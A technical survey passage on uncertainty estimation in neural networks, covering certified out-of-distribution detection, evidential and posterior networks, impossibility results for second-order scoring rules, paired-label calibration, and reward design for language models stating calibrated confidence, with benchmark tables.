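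On most datasets, CCU's test error was only slightly higher than an ordinary network's. It rose from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. The bound also guarantees that, at least 94.7% of the time, CCU has higher confidence on a random CIFAR-10 test image than on every image in a randomly chosen one of these balls. The guarantee falls short of 100% because CCU's confidence was also below 11% on 529 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

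Noise is an easy case, though. CCU measures distance between pixel values, rescaled according to how the training images vary. A few bell curves in that space can't describe the difference between a photograph of a cat and one of a fox. CCU also needs examples of outside inputs for training, which Meinke and Hein took from a collection of 80 million small images.

### Certificates for small neighbourhoods

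Two later methods give guarantees around realistic images. The guarantees cover all images that differ from a given one by at most *ε* in each pixel value, where values run from 0 to 1. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) found that CCU's bounds were vacuous for such changes, even around noise. CCU's balls are long in some directions and short in others, so a ball that contains every permitted change must be very large.

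GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection) uses interval bound propagation, which computes the range of each unit in the network from the ranges of its inputs. Suppose a unit computes 2*a* − 3*b*, with *a* between 0.5 and 0.7 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its highest possible value is 2 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.1, and its lowest is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper limit on the network's confidence, and GOOD trains the network to lower this limit on images from outside the training distribution. In one example, a CIFAR-10 network has confidence below 22.7% for every image within 0.01 of a photograph of a chimpanzee, an animal that is not among its classes.

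Enforcing a low confidence limit on all outside images can also lower a network's confidence on familiar images, because some outside images resemble them. This happened when Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the limit to a CIFAR-10 network. Its confidence was then lower on unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs than on familiar ones only 70% of the time. Enforcing the limit on only the easiest 80% of outside images raised this to 86%, but weakened the guarantee.

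GOOD also works only with fairly shallow networks, because the computed ranges widen with every layer. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this limitation by separating the two tasks. In their method, ProoD, a small network estimates the probability *s*(*x*) that an input is familiar, and any classifier can supply the class probabilities. ProoD mixes these with a uniform prediction, using *s*(*x*) as the weight. For *K* classes,

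confidence anywhere in the neighbourhood ≤ 1/*K* + ((*K* − 1)/*K*) · (highest *s* in the neighbourhood)

Only the small network needs interval bounds. With ten classes and a highest *s* of 0.02, the confidence is at most 0.12.

The small network is trained as if familiar and outside inputs were equally common, which makes *s* low even for many familiar inputs. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant to its score after training. For CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which multiplies the estimated odds that an input is familiar by about 20. This improves detection of unaltered images, but it also raises an *s* of 0.02 to 0.29 and the corresponding limit on confidence from 0.12 to 0.36.

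The table gives some of the results. "Ranking" is the chance that a random familiar image has higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. The guaranteed version is a lower bound on this chance when an adversary can alter each unfamiliar image by up to *ε* per pixel value. The GOOD rows come from Bitterwolf and colleagues, and the ProoD rows come from Meinke and colleagues. The two groups used different outside images for training.

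| Method | Familiar / unfamiliar images | *ε* | Accuracy (ordinary network) | Ranking, unaltered | Ranking, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 96.3% (95.5%) | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| GOOD | Handwritten digits / letters | 0.3 | 98.7% (99.4%) | 99.0% | 3.3% |
| GOOD, easiest 80% | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% (90.1%) | 85.6% | 42.3% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 95.0% (95.0%) | 89.8% | 46.1% |
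| ProoD | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 77.2% (77.4%) | 76.6% | 17.3% |
| ProoD | Nine types of animal / flowers | 0.01 | 97.3% (96.3%) | 96.9% | 57.5% |

ProoD reduces accuracy very little. Its guarantee is not close to perfect in any of these cases, while GOOD's is close to perfect when the two kinds of image are clearly different. A guarantee of 46% is weak in absolute terms, because giving every image the same score would produce a ranking of 50% if ties count as half. It is still much better than the result for an ordinary network, whose ranking on CIFAR-100 photographs fell to 0.7% under attack.

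The guarantee is weaker still when the score is used with a threshold to reject images. Meinke and colleagues report that with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, no method at the time, including theirs, gave a useful bound on how many altered unfamiliar images it would accept.

The second hospital can see the network's confidence on a photograph of a nail lesion without a certificate. If the confidence is low, a certificate can guarantee that tiny changes to the photograph would not have made it high. If the confidence is high, the certificate offers no protection, because its limit for the neighbourhood is at least as high. No theorem guarantees that nail lesions get low confidence in the first place, although in the experiments the limits were often low on datasets that the networks had not seen in training.

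ProoD also has a guarantee for distant inputs. The last layer of its small network has only negative weights, and the units that feed into it are never negative. As an input moves outward along a ray, these units eventually change linearly, and since they can't become negative, they can only grow or stay constant. If any of them grows, *s* goes to zero and the confidence goes to 1/*K*. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which none of the units grows, but *s* still fell to zero in all 100 directions the search produced.

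### Density as a count of observations

Posterior networks don't need examples of outside inputs. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, start from the way a statistician would estimate class probabilities from counts. With no observations, each class gets the same probability, and every observation moves the estimate towards the observed frequencies. PostNet replaces the observations with pseudo-counts. It fits a normalizing flow to the representations of each class and multiplies the density at *z* by the number of training examples in that class:

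pseudo-count of class *c* = *N*₍c₎ · *q*(*z* | *c*)

probability of class *c* = (1 + pseudo-count of *c*) / (number of classes + sum of all pseudo-counts)

Suppose the first hospital has 950 benign lesions and 50 melanomas. At a point where the density is 0.1 for benign lesions and 0.02 for melanomas, the pseudo-counts are 95 and 1, so the probability of "benign" is 96/98, or 0.98. If both densities are a thousand times lower, that probability is 0.52. A density has to integrate to one, so training can't raise the pseudo-counts around the training examples without lowering them elsewhere.

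The formula implies that the prediction returns to equal probabilities as the density goes to zero. But this guarantee covers only representations with low density, and an unfamiliar input may get a representation with high density. As the density grows, the prediction approaches the class probabilities implied by the fitted flows, which match the true frequencies only if the flows are accurate. The pseudo-counts also depend on the choice of coordinates, because density does.

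Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, connect the limit to the input. Their version, NatPN, uses a single flow for all classes and can also predict quantities and counts. Its evidence *n*(*x*) is a fixed budget multiplied by the density at the representation of *x*, and its prediction is a weighted average:

prediction = (*n*₀ · default + *n*(*x*) · network's prediction) / (*n*₀ + *n*(*x*))

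where *n*₀ is the weight of the default prediction. The theorem requires three things:

- The encoder is a ReLU network.
- In each of its regions, the rows of the matrix that maps inputs to representations are linearly independent.
- The density has bounded derivatives.

Then for almost any *x*, the evidence at α*x* goes to zero as α grows, and the prediction returns to the default. The proof uses the same idea as the overconfidence theorem but reaches the opposite result. In the last region that α*x* enters, the representation moves away in a straight line, so an ordinary class score grows but a density goes to zero.

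The theorem gives no distance at which the evidence becomes small, so it guarantees nothing about the evidence at any particular input. It also holds for an encoder with feature collapse. In the toy problem, the encoder that keeps *x*₁ and discards *x*₂ meets the conditions on the encoder, since its matrix has only one row, which isn't zero. But it gives (1, 1000) the same evidence as (1, 0). Along the ray through (1, 1000), the representation reaches 10 only at (10, 10,000). Along the ray through (0, 1), the evidence never falls, which the theorem permits because it covers almost all inputs, not every input.

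### Photographs are neither far away nor nearly identical

Multiplying all the pixel values of a photograph by a constant changes its brightness and moves it along a ray of the kind in these theorems. But pixel values have a maximum. If the brightest one in a photograph is 0.8, the photograph can move outward only by a factor of 1.25 before it stops being a valid image, and making it darker moves it inward. Hein and colleagues point out that, for this reason, their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. The limits for CCU, ProoD and NatPN don't directly apply to images either. Limits at infinity are more relevant to inputs without a natural maximum, such as a laboratory value that someone enters in the wrong unit.

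Overconfidence can still occur among valid images. Hein and colleagues set every value above 1 in their scaled-up noise images back to 1. Ordinary networks had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. Training on noise reduced this share to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and to zero for the digits, but only to 50.2% for house numbers. The theorem therefore points to a real weakness, but a proof about behavior at infinity can't establish that a method has removed this weakness among valid images.

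Neither kind of guarantee properly covers blurred or differently lit photographs. In a 32 by 32 colour image, changing every value by 0.05 moves the image a distance of 2.8, compared with 55 between a black image and a white one. The altered image is still close to the original, so CCU's density for familiar inputs may be high there and its bound on confidence close to 1. But the change to each value is five times the *ε* of 0.01 that the certificates for CIFAR-10 allow. Those certificates are also meant for alterations of unfamiliar images, and GOOD and ProoD aren't designed to control what happens when blur or different lighting alters a familiar one.

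Even where a bound on confidence applies, it doesn't make the confidence accurate. CCU lowers the confidence without changing the predicted label, and Meinke and Hein note that the classifier's accuracy would be unaffected if the outside inputs did belong to its task. If the classifier still labels nearly all distant photographs correctly, a confidence close to 1/*M* is a calibration error. The hospital could send these low-confidence photographs to a doctor, but it would have no guarantee about the accuracy of the labels on which the network remains confident.

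## Training a model to report its own uncertainty

CCU and posterior networks limit confidence through formulas fixed before training. Another approach is to choose a training loss that is lowest when the model reports its uncertainty accurately. Such losses exist for class probabilities, but they exist for a network's uncertainty about those probabilities only if the training data contain more than one label for the same input.

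### What proper scoring rules achieve

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, distinguish proper from strictly proper scoring rules. A rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Suppose a lesion has a melanoma probability of *q* and the network forecasts *s*. The expected Brier score is

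*q*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *q*)*s*² = (*s* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the term before it is zero only if *s* = *q*, so the Brier score is strictly proper. With *q* = 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21, a forecast of 0.5 has 0.25 and a forecast of 0 has 0.30. The log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is strictly proper too. It is the usual training loss for classifiers, where it is called cross-entropy. The error rate is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.3 and 0.01 both lead to the label "benign", which is wrong 30% of the time.

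Training doesn't minimise the expected loss for each lesion separately. It minimises an average over the training data, which weakens the incentive in three ways:

- If the encoder gives a group of lesions the same representation, the network can't forecast each one's probability. The best it can do is to forecast the average for the group.
- The training data usually contain each photograph once, with one label. A network flexible enough to memorise them gets its lowest training loss by giving every label a probability of 1.
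- Photographs that never occur in training add nothing to the average. The network can forecast anything for a lesion under a fingernail without changing its training loss.

A strictly proper scoring rule also doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. A forecast of 0.5 is equally good for a lesion that is truly borderline and for one that the network can't distinguish from clear cases of both classes.

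### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018, is meant to separate these cases in one forward pass. The network outputs a probability distribution over possible outcome probabilities, called a second-order distribution. With two classes, it outputs a positive number *a* for melanoma and another, *b*, for benign, and these define a beta distribution over the melanoma probability. With more classes, it outputs one number per class, and these define a Dirichlet distribution.

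The mean, *a*/(*a* + *b*), is the prediction, and the sum *a* + *b* works like a count of past observations. When *a* = *b* = 1, every melanoma probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. When *a* = *b* = 50, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is only 0.05. Posterior networks derive similar counts from a density, whereas here the last layer produces them directly.

The training data contain labels but no second-order distributions, so the loss has to compare a distribution with a single label. Sensoy and colleagues average the Brier score over the distribution. If *m* is its mean, *v* its variance and *y* the label (1 for melanoma, 0 for benign), then

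average Brier score = (*m* − *y*)² + *v*

The variance *v* adds to the loss whatever the label is, so the loss is always lowest when *v* = 0. If 3 of 10 indistinguishable lesions are melanomas, the network minimizes its loss by reporting a probability of 0.3 with zero variance. The same report minimizes the loss if 300 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, even though the network then has a hundred times as much data.

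Evidential methods therefore add a penalty for certainty. The full loss is

average Brier score + λ · (divergence of the distribution from an even one)

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the reported distribution differs from one that treats all probabilities as equally plausible. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Why existing losses fail

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) analysed both versions of the loss. They asked for two properties in the simple case where one input occurs repeatedly with independent labels. First, the reported uncertainty should on average never rise as labels accumulate, and should fall at some point. Second, as the number of labels goes to infinity, the distribution should shrink to a single point at the true probability.

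Bengs and colleagues prove that the loss without a penalty fails for every convex scoring rule, including the Brier and log scores, because the best report is always a single point, which expresses complete certainty. With a penalty, some uncertainty remains however many labels there are if the penalty weight λ is too large, and the best report is again certain from the start if λ is too small. They acknowledge that there may be a gap between these two ranges of λ.

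For the Brier score, a direct calculation closes this gap. If a share *f* of the labels is "melanoma" and the network may report any distribution, the loss is lowest for a density proportional to

exp(−(*s* − *f*)²/λ)

This is a bell curve around *f*, cut off at 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of about √(λ/2). With λ = 0.02 and *f* = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.1 whether there are 10 labels or 10 million. The number of labels has no effect because the penalty applies to every training example, so it grows as fast as the evidence. A Bayesian prior, by contrast, counts only once for the whole dataset, so its influence shrinks as labels are added.

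The simulations in the same paper don't show this constant width. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the entropy of the best distribution fell from 7.4 bits after 10 labels to 1.6 bits after 100,000. Entropy here ranges from 0 for a single point to about 10 for an even distribution. These values match what a penalty applied once to the whole dataset would produce. The simulations do show how much the best distribution depends on λ. With 100 labels, its entropy was 0 for λ = 0.00001 and 9.7 for λ = 10.

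An engineer could make λ shrink as the dataset grows, but Bengs and colleagues object that the engineer would then be controlling the uncertainty. There is also a practical problem, because the relevant number for a network is how many training photographs resemble the one in question, which the reported uncertainty was supposed to reflect.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extended the criticism from a single repeated input to networks, and from classification to predicting quantities and counts. They compared the reported distribution with a reference distribution, which one would find by drawing many new training sets of the same size, training an ordinary network on each, and recording how much the networks' predictions for an input vary. They claim that a second-order method should come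 close to this reference if the rest of the design is the same, but not that the reference is the true epistemic uncertainty.

Some evidential methods compute the loss from the mean of the distribution. This loss is the same for distributions with the same mean, such as *a* = *b* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 50, so minimizing it doesn't identify a unique distribution. Other methods average the loss over the distribution. If the scoring rule is convex and the network is flexible enough, one of their lowest-loss solutions is complete certainty at every training input.

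A penalty removes both problems but creates what Jürgens and colleagues call an uncertainty budget. The value of λ fixes how much uncertainty the network reports over the training set as a whole, whether or not this matches how much its predictions would vary. However, their theorem about penalties shows only that, for any data distribution, the reported distribution differs from the reference for some λ and some input. This doesn't rule out that a well-chosen λ comes close, or gives a good match at most inputs.

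Experiments by Jürgens and colleagues suggest that such a λ may be hard to find. The task had one input variable, with training data in only half of its range, and the chance of a positive label varied between 0.5 and 0.9. They estimated the reference distribution by retraining on 100 new datasets. The evidential networks' distributions stayed relatively far from it for all six values of λ from 0 to 0.5, both inside and outside the range of the training data. When the loss used only the mean, 40 runs on the same 1,000 examples gave widely different values of *a* and *b*. When the loss averaged over the distribution without a penalty, *a* and *b* were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

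These results are about how much uncertainty a network reports. An evidential network can still assign more uncertainty to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, which is all that out-of-distribution detection requires. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains why evidential methods often do well on that task. The hospital could use the reported uncertainty to decide which photographs a doctor should see first, but not to conclude that the probability of melanoma lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

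### Why no loss can work with one label

A better loss might avoid these failures, so Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extended proper scoring rules to second-order distributions. Suppose *Q* describes how the true probabilities are distributed. A second-order loss *L* is strictly proper if reporting *Q* gives a lower expected loss than reporting any other distribution *R*.

A short argument shows that no such loss exists. The expected loss of reporting *R* is

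∑ (average probability of label *y* under *Q*) · *L*(*R*, *y*)

with the sum running over the labels. The distribution *Q* enters only through its average probabilities. Consider two possibilities for a lesion:

- The melanoma probability is certainly one half.
- The melanoma probability is either 0 or 1, and both are equally likely.

The average is one half in both cases, so for any choice of *L*, a given report has the same expected loss in both. If "certainly one half" is the only best report in the first case, it is also the only best report in the second, where it is wrong.

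The published theorem makes the stronger claim that two groups of losses aren't even proper. Losses in the first group are nearly continuous and are lower exactly when the average probability of the actual label is higher. In the second group, some report has a lower loss for a label than another report that gives this label a higher average probability. A penalty that favours even distributions can have this effect. The second group must also satisfy an inequality that limits how the losses for the remaining labels may differ.

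The claim about the first group can't be right as stated. For two classes, the Brier score of the mean prediction belongs to that group, yet it is proper, because reporting the true *Q* always gives the lowest expected loss. It isn't strictly proper, because every other distribution with the same mean does equally well. This counterexample doesn't affect Bengs and colleagues' conclusion that there seems to be no strictly proper second-order loss.

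They infer that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian. A Bayesian method needs a prior, which partly determines how much uncertainty the method reports. But their argument assumes that the loss depends on one label at a time, so it doesn't rule out a non-Bayesian method whose loss depends on several labels at once.

### Two labels for the same input

Suppose the hospital asks two pathologists to label each photograph independently. If the chance of "melanoma" is one half for every photograph in a group, the two labels agree half the time. If the chance is 0 for half of the photographs and 1 for the rest, they always agree. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example with X-rays of bones that may need a cast. If each X-ray has only one label, half of the labels are positive in both cases,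 so no amount of data can distinguish the two cases.

In general, let *m* be the average chance of "melanoma" in a group of photographs that the network can't distinguish, and *v* the variance of that chance within the group. Then

share of photographs with two different labels = 2 · (*m*(1 − *m*) − *v*)

If half of the photographs have a chance of 0.9 and half have 0.1, *m* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.16, so the labels differ for 18% of photographs. The hospital can measure *m* and how often the labels differ, then calculate *v* from them.

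This changes what epistemic uncertainty means. In the case Bengs and colleagues studied, an input has one fixed probability, and the uncertainty comes from having seen too few labels. Here, epistemic uncertainty is the variation in the true probability among inputs that the network treats alike. This variation is a property of the data, so one can check the model's report of it.

#### Learning from pairs

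Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a network to predict both labels jointly. For ten classes, it outputs a probability for each of the 100 possible pairs, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. The network's uncertainty then follows from how much its prediction of one label would change if it knew the other:

*V* = *p*(melanoma) · [*p*(melanoma, given that the other label is melanoma) − *p*(melanoma)]

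Suppose *p*(melanoma) is 0.5. If seeing the other label doesn't change this probability, *V* is 0. If it raises the probability to 0.82, *V* is 0.16, as in the group with chances of 0.9 and 0.1. If it raises the probability to 1, *V* is 0.25, the largest possible value. Johnson and colleagues compare this with letting a student look at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer.

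They prove that a network calibrated on pairs reports exactly the right mean and variance for each group of inputs that it treats alike. This leads to a bound for individual probabilities. If *s* is the network's melanoma probability and *q* the true one, then for any β between 0 and 1,

the chance that *s* and *q* differ by √(*V*/β) or more is at most β

With *V* = 0.0005 and β = 0.05, at least 95% of such photographs have a true probability within 0.1 of the reported one. With *V* = 0.01, the margin is 0.45, which is hardly useful. The bound also holds for a subset that the hospital selects using only the network's outputs, such as the photographs with a low *V*, but it may not hold for a subset chosen another way, such as patients over 70.

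This comes close to the guarantee that the hospital wanted: when the network reports low uncertainty, its probability is usually accurate. But it assumes perfect calibration on pairs, and a trained network will only approximate this. For two classes, Johnson and colleagues can drop the assumption if there are separate calibration data with two labels per input. Because the labels are independent,

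average of (*y*₁ − *s*)(*y*₂ − *s*) = average of (*s* − *q*)²

The left side contains only known quantities. The method divides each product by the reported variance, averages the results, and widens the margins if the network has understated its errors. The guarantee holds for any network and any relation between inputs and labels, but only on average over inputs. The method can require a lot of data, and the published illustration uses a million calibration pairs.

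The bound for covariate shift multiplies the mean squared error on the training distribution by *B*, the largest factor by which any input becomes more common. The equation also lets us measure that error exactly from pairs of labels, which isn't possible with single labels. For the classifier that always states 0.7, the average product is 0 if its confidence is exact and 0.04 if it is off by 0.2 on every photograph.

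The shift still weakens the guarantee by the factor *B*. If up to 5% of photographs fall outside the margin at the first hospital, up to 5*B*% may do so at the second, which is 100% when *B* = 20.

#### How well pairs work

Johnson and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10H, which gives each CIFAR-10 test image more than 50 human labels. With this many labels, they could estimate the true probabilities and compare the variance that each method reported with its actual squared error. The table gives both, summed over the ten classes and averaged over eight training runs. In the harder version, they scrambled the middle of each image and added extra classes, in both training and testing.

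| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported variance, harder version | Actual squared error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

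The variance SNGP reported was about a tenth of its actual error, but the two nearly matched when the same architecture learned from pairs. The ensemble reported the same variance on both versions, although its error almost tripled. These are averages, but Johnson and colleagues also compared reported variance with squared error within groups of similar reports, and the gap was smallest for SNGP trained on pairs.

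The test images came from the same collection as the images used for the final training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens under a deployment shift. A hint comes from an experiment in which a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π from two sample answers to each question. In theory, the share of the model's statements that the true process would never produce is at most 1 − *C*, where *C* is the probability of a statement divided by its probability once the model has seen the same statement as the other answer. The share of false statements was usually slightly below this bound, as the theory predicts.

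A calibrated model can never have a *C* above 1, but this one sometimes did. In rare cases *C* was around 10,000 or more, which would indicate extreme confidence under the formula. This happened mostly when the sampled statement was malformed and unlike anything in the training data. Johnson and colleagues suggest treating any *C* far from 1 as a warning, which catches these cases but isn't part of the theorem.

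#### More than two labels

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to *k* labels per input. They call a network higher-order calibrated if the second-order distribution it reports matches the mixture of true probabilities across all inputs that get the same report. For the group with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, such a network would have to report those two values with equal weight.

The main theorem is that such a network's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over all inputs that receive the same report. Its epistemic uncertainty equals the average divergence of the true probabilities from their mean across those inputs. The theorem makes no assumption about how labels depend on inputs. Like ordinary calibration, though, the guarantee holds on average over a group of inputs, not for each input.

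Full higher-order calibration needs infinitely many labels per input. With *k* labels per input, a network can approximate it with an error bound proportional to 1/√*k*, so four times as many labels halve the bound. Two labels are enough if one measures uncertainty by squared error, because a group's aleatoric uncertainty is then the average of *q*(1 − *q*), which is half the share of photographs on which two labels differ. Entropy can need more labels because it depends on finer details of the mixture.

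Ahdritz and colleagues also show how to add this to an existing classifier. They sort inputs into groups by the classifier's prediction and learn the mixture in each group from inputs with several labels. With *k* labels per input, the number of examples required grows like the number of classes to the power *k*. For ten classes, going from two labels per input to four multiplies the number of examples by about 100.

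Some tasks don't allow repeated labels. Ahdritz and colleagues mention health outcomes, which happen once per patient. The hospital can ask several pathologists about the same photograph, but their labels show the chance that a pathologist calls a lesion melanoma, which may differ from the chance that it is melanoma. If they all make the same mistake about an unusual lesion, the network learns to report certainty. When a large model supplies the labels for training a smaller one, extra labels are easy to get, but the guarantee applies to the large model's answers.

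The guarantee also depends on the mix of inputs within each group. If the second hospital has only the photographs with a chance of 0.9, a report of "0.1 or 0.9, equally likely" has the wrong mean and variance. It still includes the true value, so it is more useful than a plain 0.5. For photographs outside the training distribution, the report may not include the true value at all.

### Rewarding language models for accurate confidence

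A language model can state its confidence in words, for instance by ending an answer with "confidence: 0.7". This requires only one set of weights and one answer, though the network runs once for every word or part of a word rather than in a single forward pass. If someone can check the answers, a proper scoring rule can reward the model for stating its confidence accurately.

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a reward, commonly gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The stated confidence then has no effect on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the confidence:

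reward = *c* − (*s* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s* is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *p*)*s*² = *p*² − (*s* − *p*)²

Stating a confidence of *p* therefore maximizes the expected reward, which is then *p*². With *p* = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.49, while stating 1 gives 0.40.

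The reward for correctness is necessary. Without it, the best expected reward for an answer with probability *p* of being correct would be −*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A model could get a perfect score by answering every question with nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. With the combined reward, the best expected reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and state the actual chance that it is correct.

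Damani and colleagues extend the result to other bounded proper scoring rules. The log score is unbounded, and using it could reward a model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for a plausible one. With natural logarithms, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would get 0.

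In experiments, training with the combined reward made stated confidence much better calibrated without reducing accuracy, both on questions like those in training and on other question sets. Training on correctness alone made calibration worse. Even with the combined reward, calibration error often remained high on the other question sets.

This is compatible with the derivation, which describes the best policy for questions that occur in training. The model maximises

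average over training questions of [*p*² − (*s* − *p*)²]

Rare questions have little influence on this average. Suppose one training question in 1,000 is about drug interactions, and the model states 0.9 on these although it gets only 30% of them right. This lowers its average reward on those questions by 0.36, but its average reward over all questions by only 0.00036. If no training question is about drug interactions, two models that differ only in their confidence on such questions get the same reward. Training could produce either one, depending on how the model generalises, which the scoring rule doesn't determine.

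### Question sets that differ from the training data

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, measured how calibration changes when a language model is tested on questions other than those it was trained on. They took confidence to be the softmax probability of the chosen option in a multiple-choice question, not a number the model states in its answer. They observed that calibration error tends to be lowest early in training. After that, accuracy improves only slightly while confidence keeps rising.

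A model trained with cross-entropy can be poorly calibrated even though cross-entropy is strictly proper. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained with cross-entropy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. On test questions from the same set, it answered 81% correctly but had a calibration error of 17.2%. Cross-entropy favours accurate probabilities in expectation, but the model sees a limited number of questions in training and can learn to be nearly certain of each answer.

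Their method, EUA-Cal, keeps a copy of the model from the early stage and then continues training with two additional penalties. One grows as the model's predictions depart from those of the early copy. The other grows as they depart from a second set of predictions, based on how similar the early copy's representation of a question is to the average representation for each answer option.

The table gives the calibration error of the same language model after training on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions. SciQ also contains science questions, while CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. The information bottleneck in the third row, an addition to evidential training, suppresses excessive evidence.

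| Training method | ARC-Easy (familiar) | SciQ | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.5% | 6.7% | 18.3% | 25.4% |
| Evidential | 2.6% | 2.3% | 13.3% | 18.4% |
| Evidential with information bottleneck | 2.5% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| EUA-Cal | 1.7% | 2.5% | 9.3% | 12.5% |

EUA-Cal halved the error of ordinary training on the two hardest shifts, but on ARC-Challenge it also lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 77.6%. Evidential training helped too. This is consistent with the impossibility results, because they concern the spread of the second-order distribution and this test uses only its mean. The penalty for certainty pulls the mean towards equal probabilities, which probably helps when a model is overconfident.

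The evidential methods' good result depends partly on how one measures calibration. Expected calibration error groups predictions into intervals of confidence. When Xie and colleagues instead used groups with equal numbers of predictions, the evidential method's error on SciQ rose from 2.3% to 5.5%, while EUA-Cal's rose only from 2.5% to 3.1%.

Even EUA-Cal had an error of 12.5% on CommonsenseQA, more than seven times its 1.7% on familiar questions. A hospital that tested the model only on familiar questions would not have seen the higher error. The method selects the early copy by its calibration on validation data, and no theorem guarantees that this calibration will hold for other kinds of questions.

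## How the methods behave in tests under shift

If a method fails on a single shift, that refutes the general claim that its uncertainty is reliable, but a success supports the claim only for the shifts tested. A method that passes on 15 kinds of image corruption could still fail on up to 18% of the kinds it will encounter in use, at 95% confidence, even if the 15 were a random sample of those kinds. Researchers don't sample corruptions at random, and they tend to choose ones that are easy to simulate.

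Many later tests followed the design that Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues used in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained models on ordinary data, then measured accuracy and calibration on data that differed from it by increasing amounts, such as images with five levels of noise or blur. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, though ensembles performed best overall. Temperature scaling worked well on data like the training data but often failed under even moderate shift.

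### Error ranking under gradual shift

Postels and colleagues applied this design to deterministic methods. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on copies of the test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They also adapted three of the methods to semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. One segmentation test used corrupted photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes. The other used the driving simulator CARLA. The researchers trained the networks on midday scenes in four simulated towns, then gradually lowered the sun below the horizon and increased the rain in four steps.

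The paper uses "calibration" to mean error ranking. The table shows the AUROC for this ranking (0.5 is guessing) for six methods, averaged over five training runs. MIR trains the encoder to reconstruct its input and then, like DDU, measures density.

| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
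| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU's density ranked errors worse than the softmax entropy of an ordinary network in all four tests. In CARLA it did slightly worse than chance, giving a misclassified pixel a higher uncertainty score than a correctly classified one only 46.7% of the time. DDU's accuracy was close to that of the ordinary network, so the classifier hadn't failed. Postels and colleagues also report that the deterministic methods were competitive at out-of-distribution detection. The density indicated how unfamiliar an image was, but gave little information about whether its predicted label was right.

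The design of the test makes this result more striking. For each type of corruption, Postels and colleagues pooled the clean images with all five levels of corrupted ones before computing the ranking. Networks make more mistakes on corrupted images, so a score can rank errors better than chance just by detecting corruption. Suppose half of the images are clean, with 10% errors, and half are corrupted, with 50% errors. A score that only tells the two halves apart would rank a random error as more uncertain than a random correct prediction 74% of the time, with ties broken at random.

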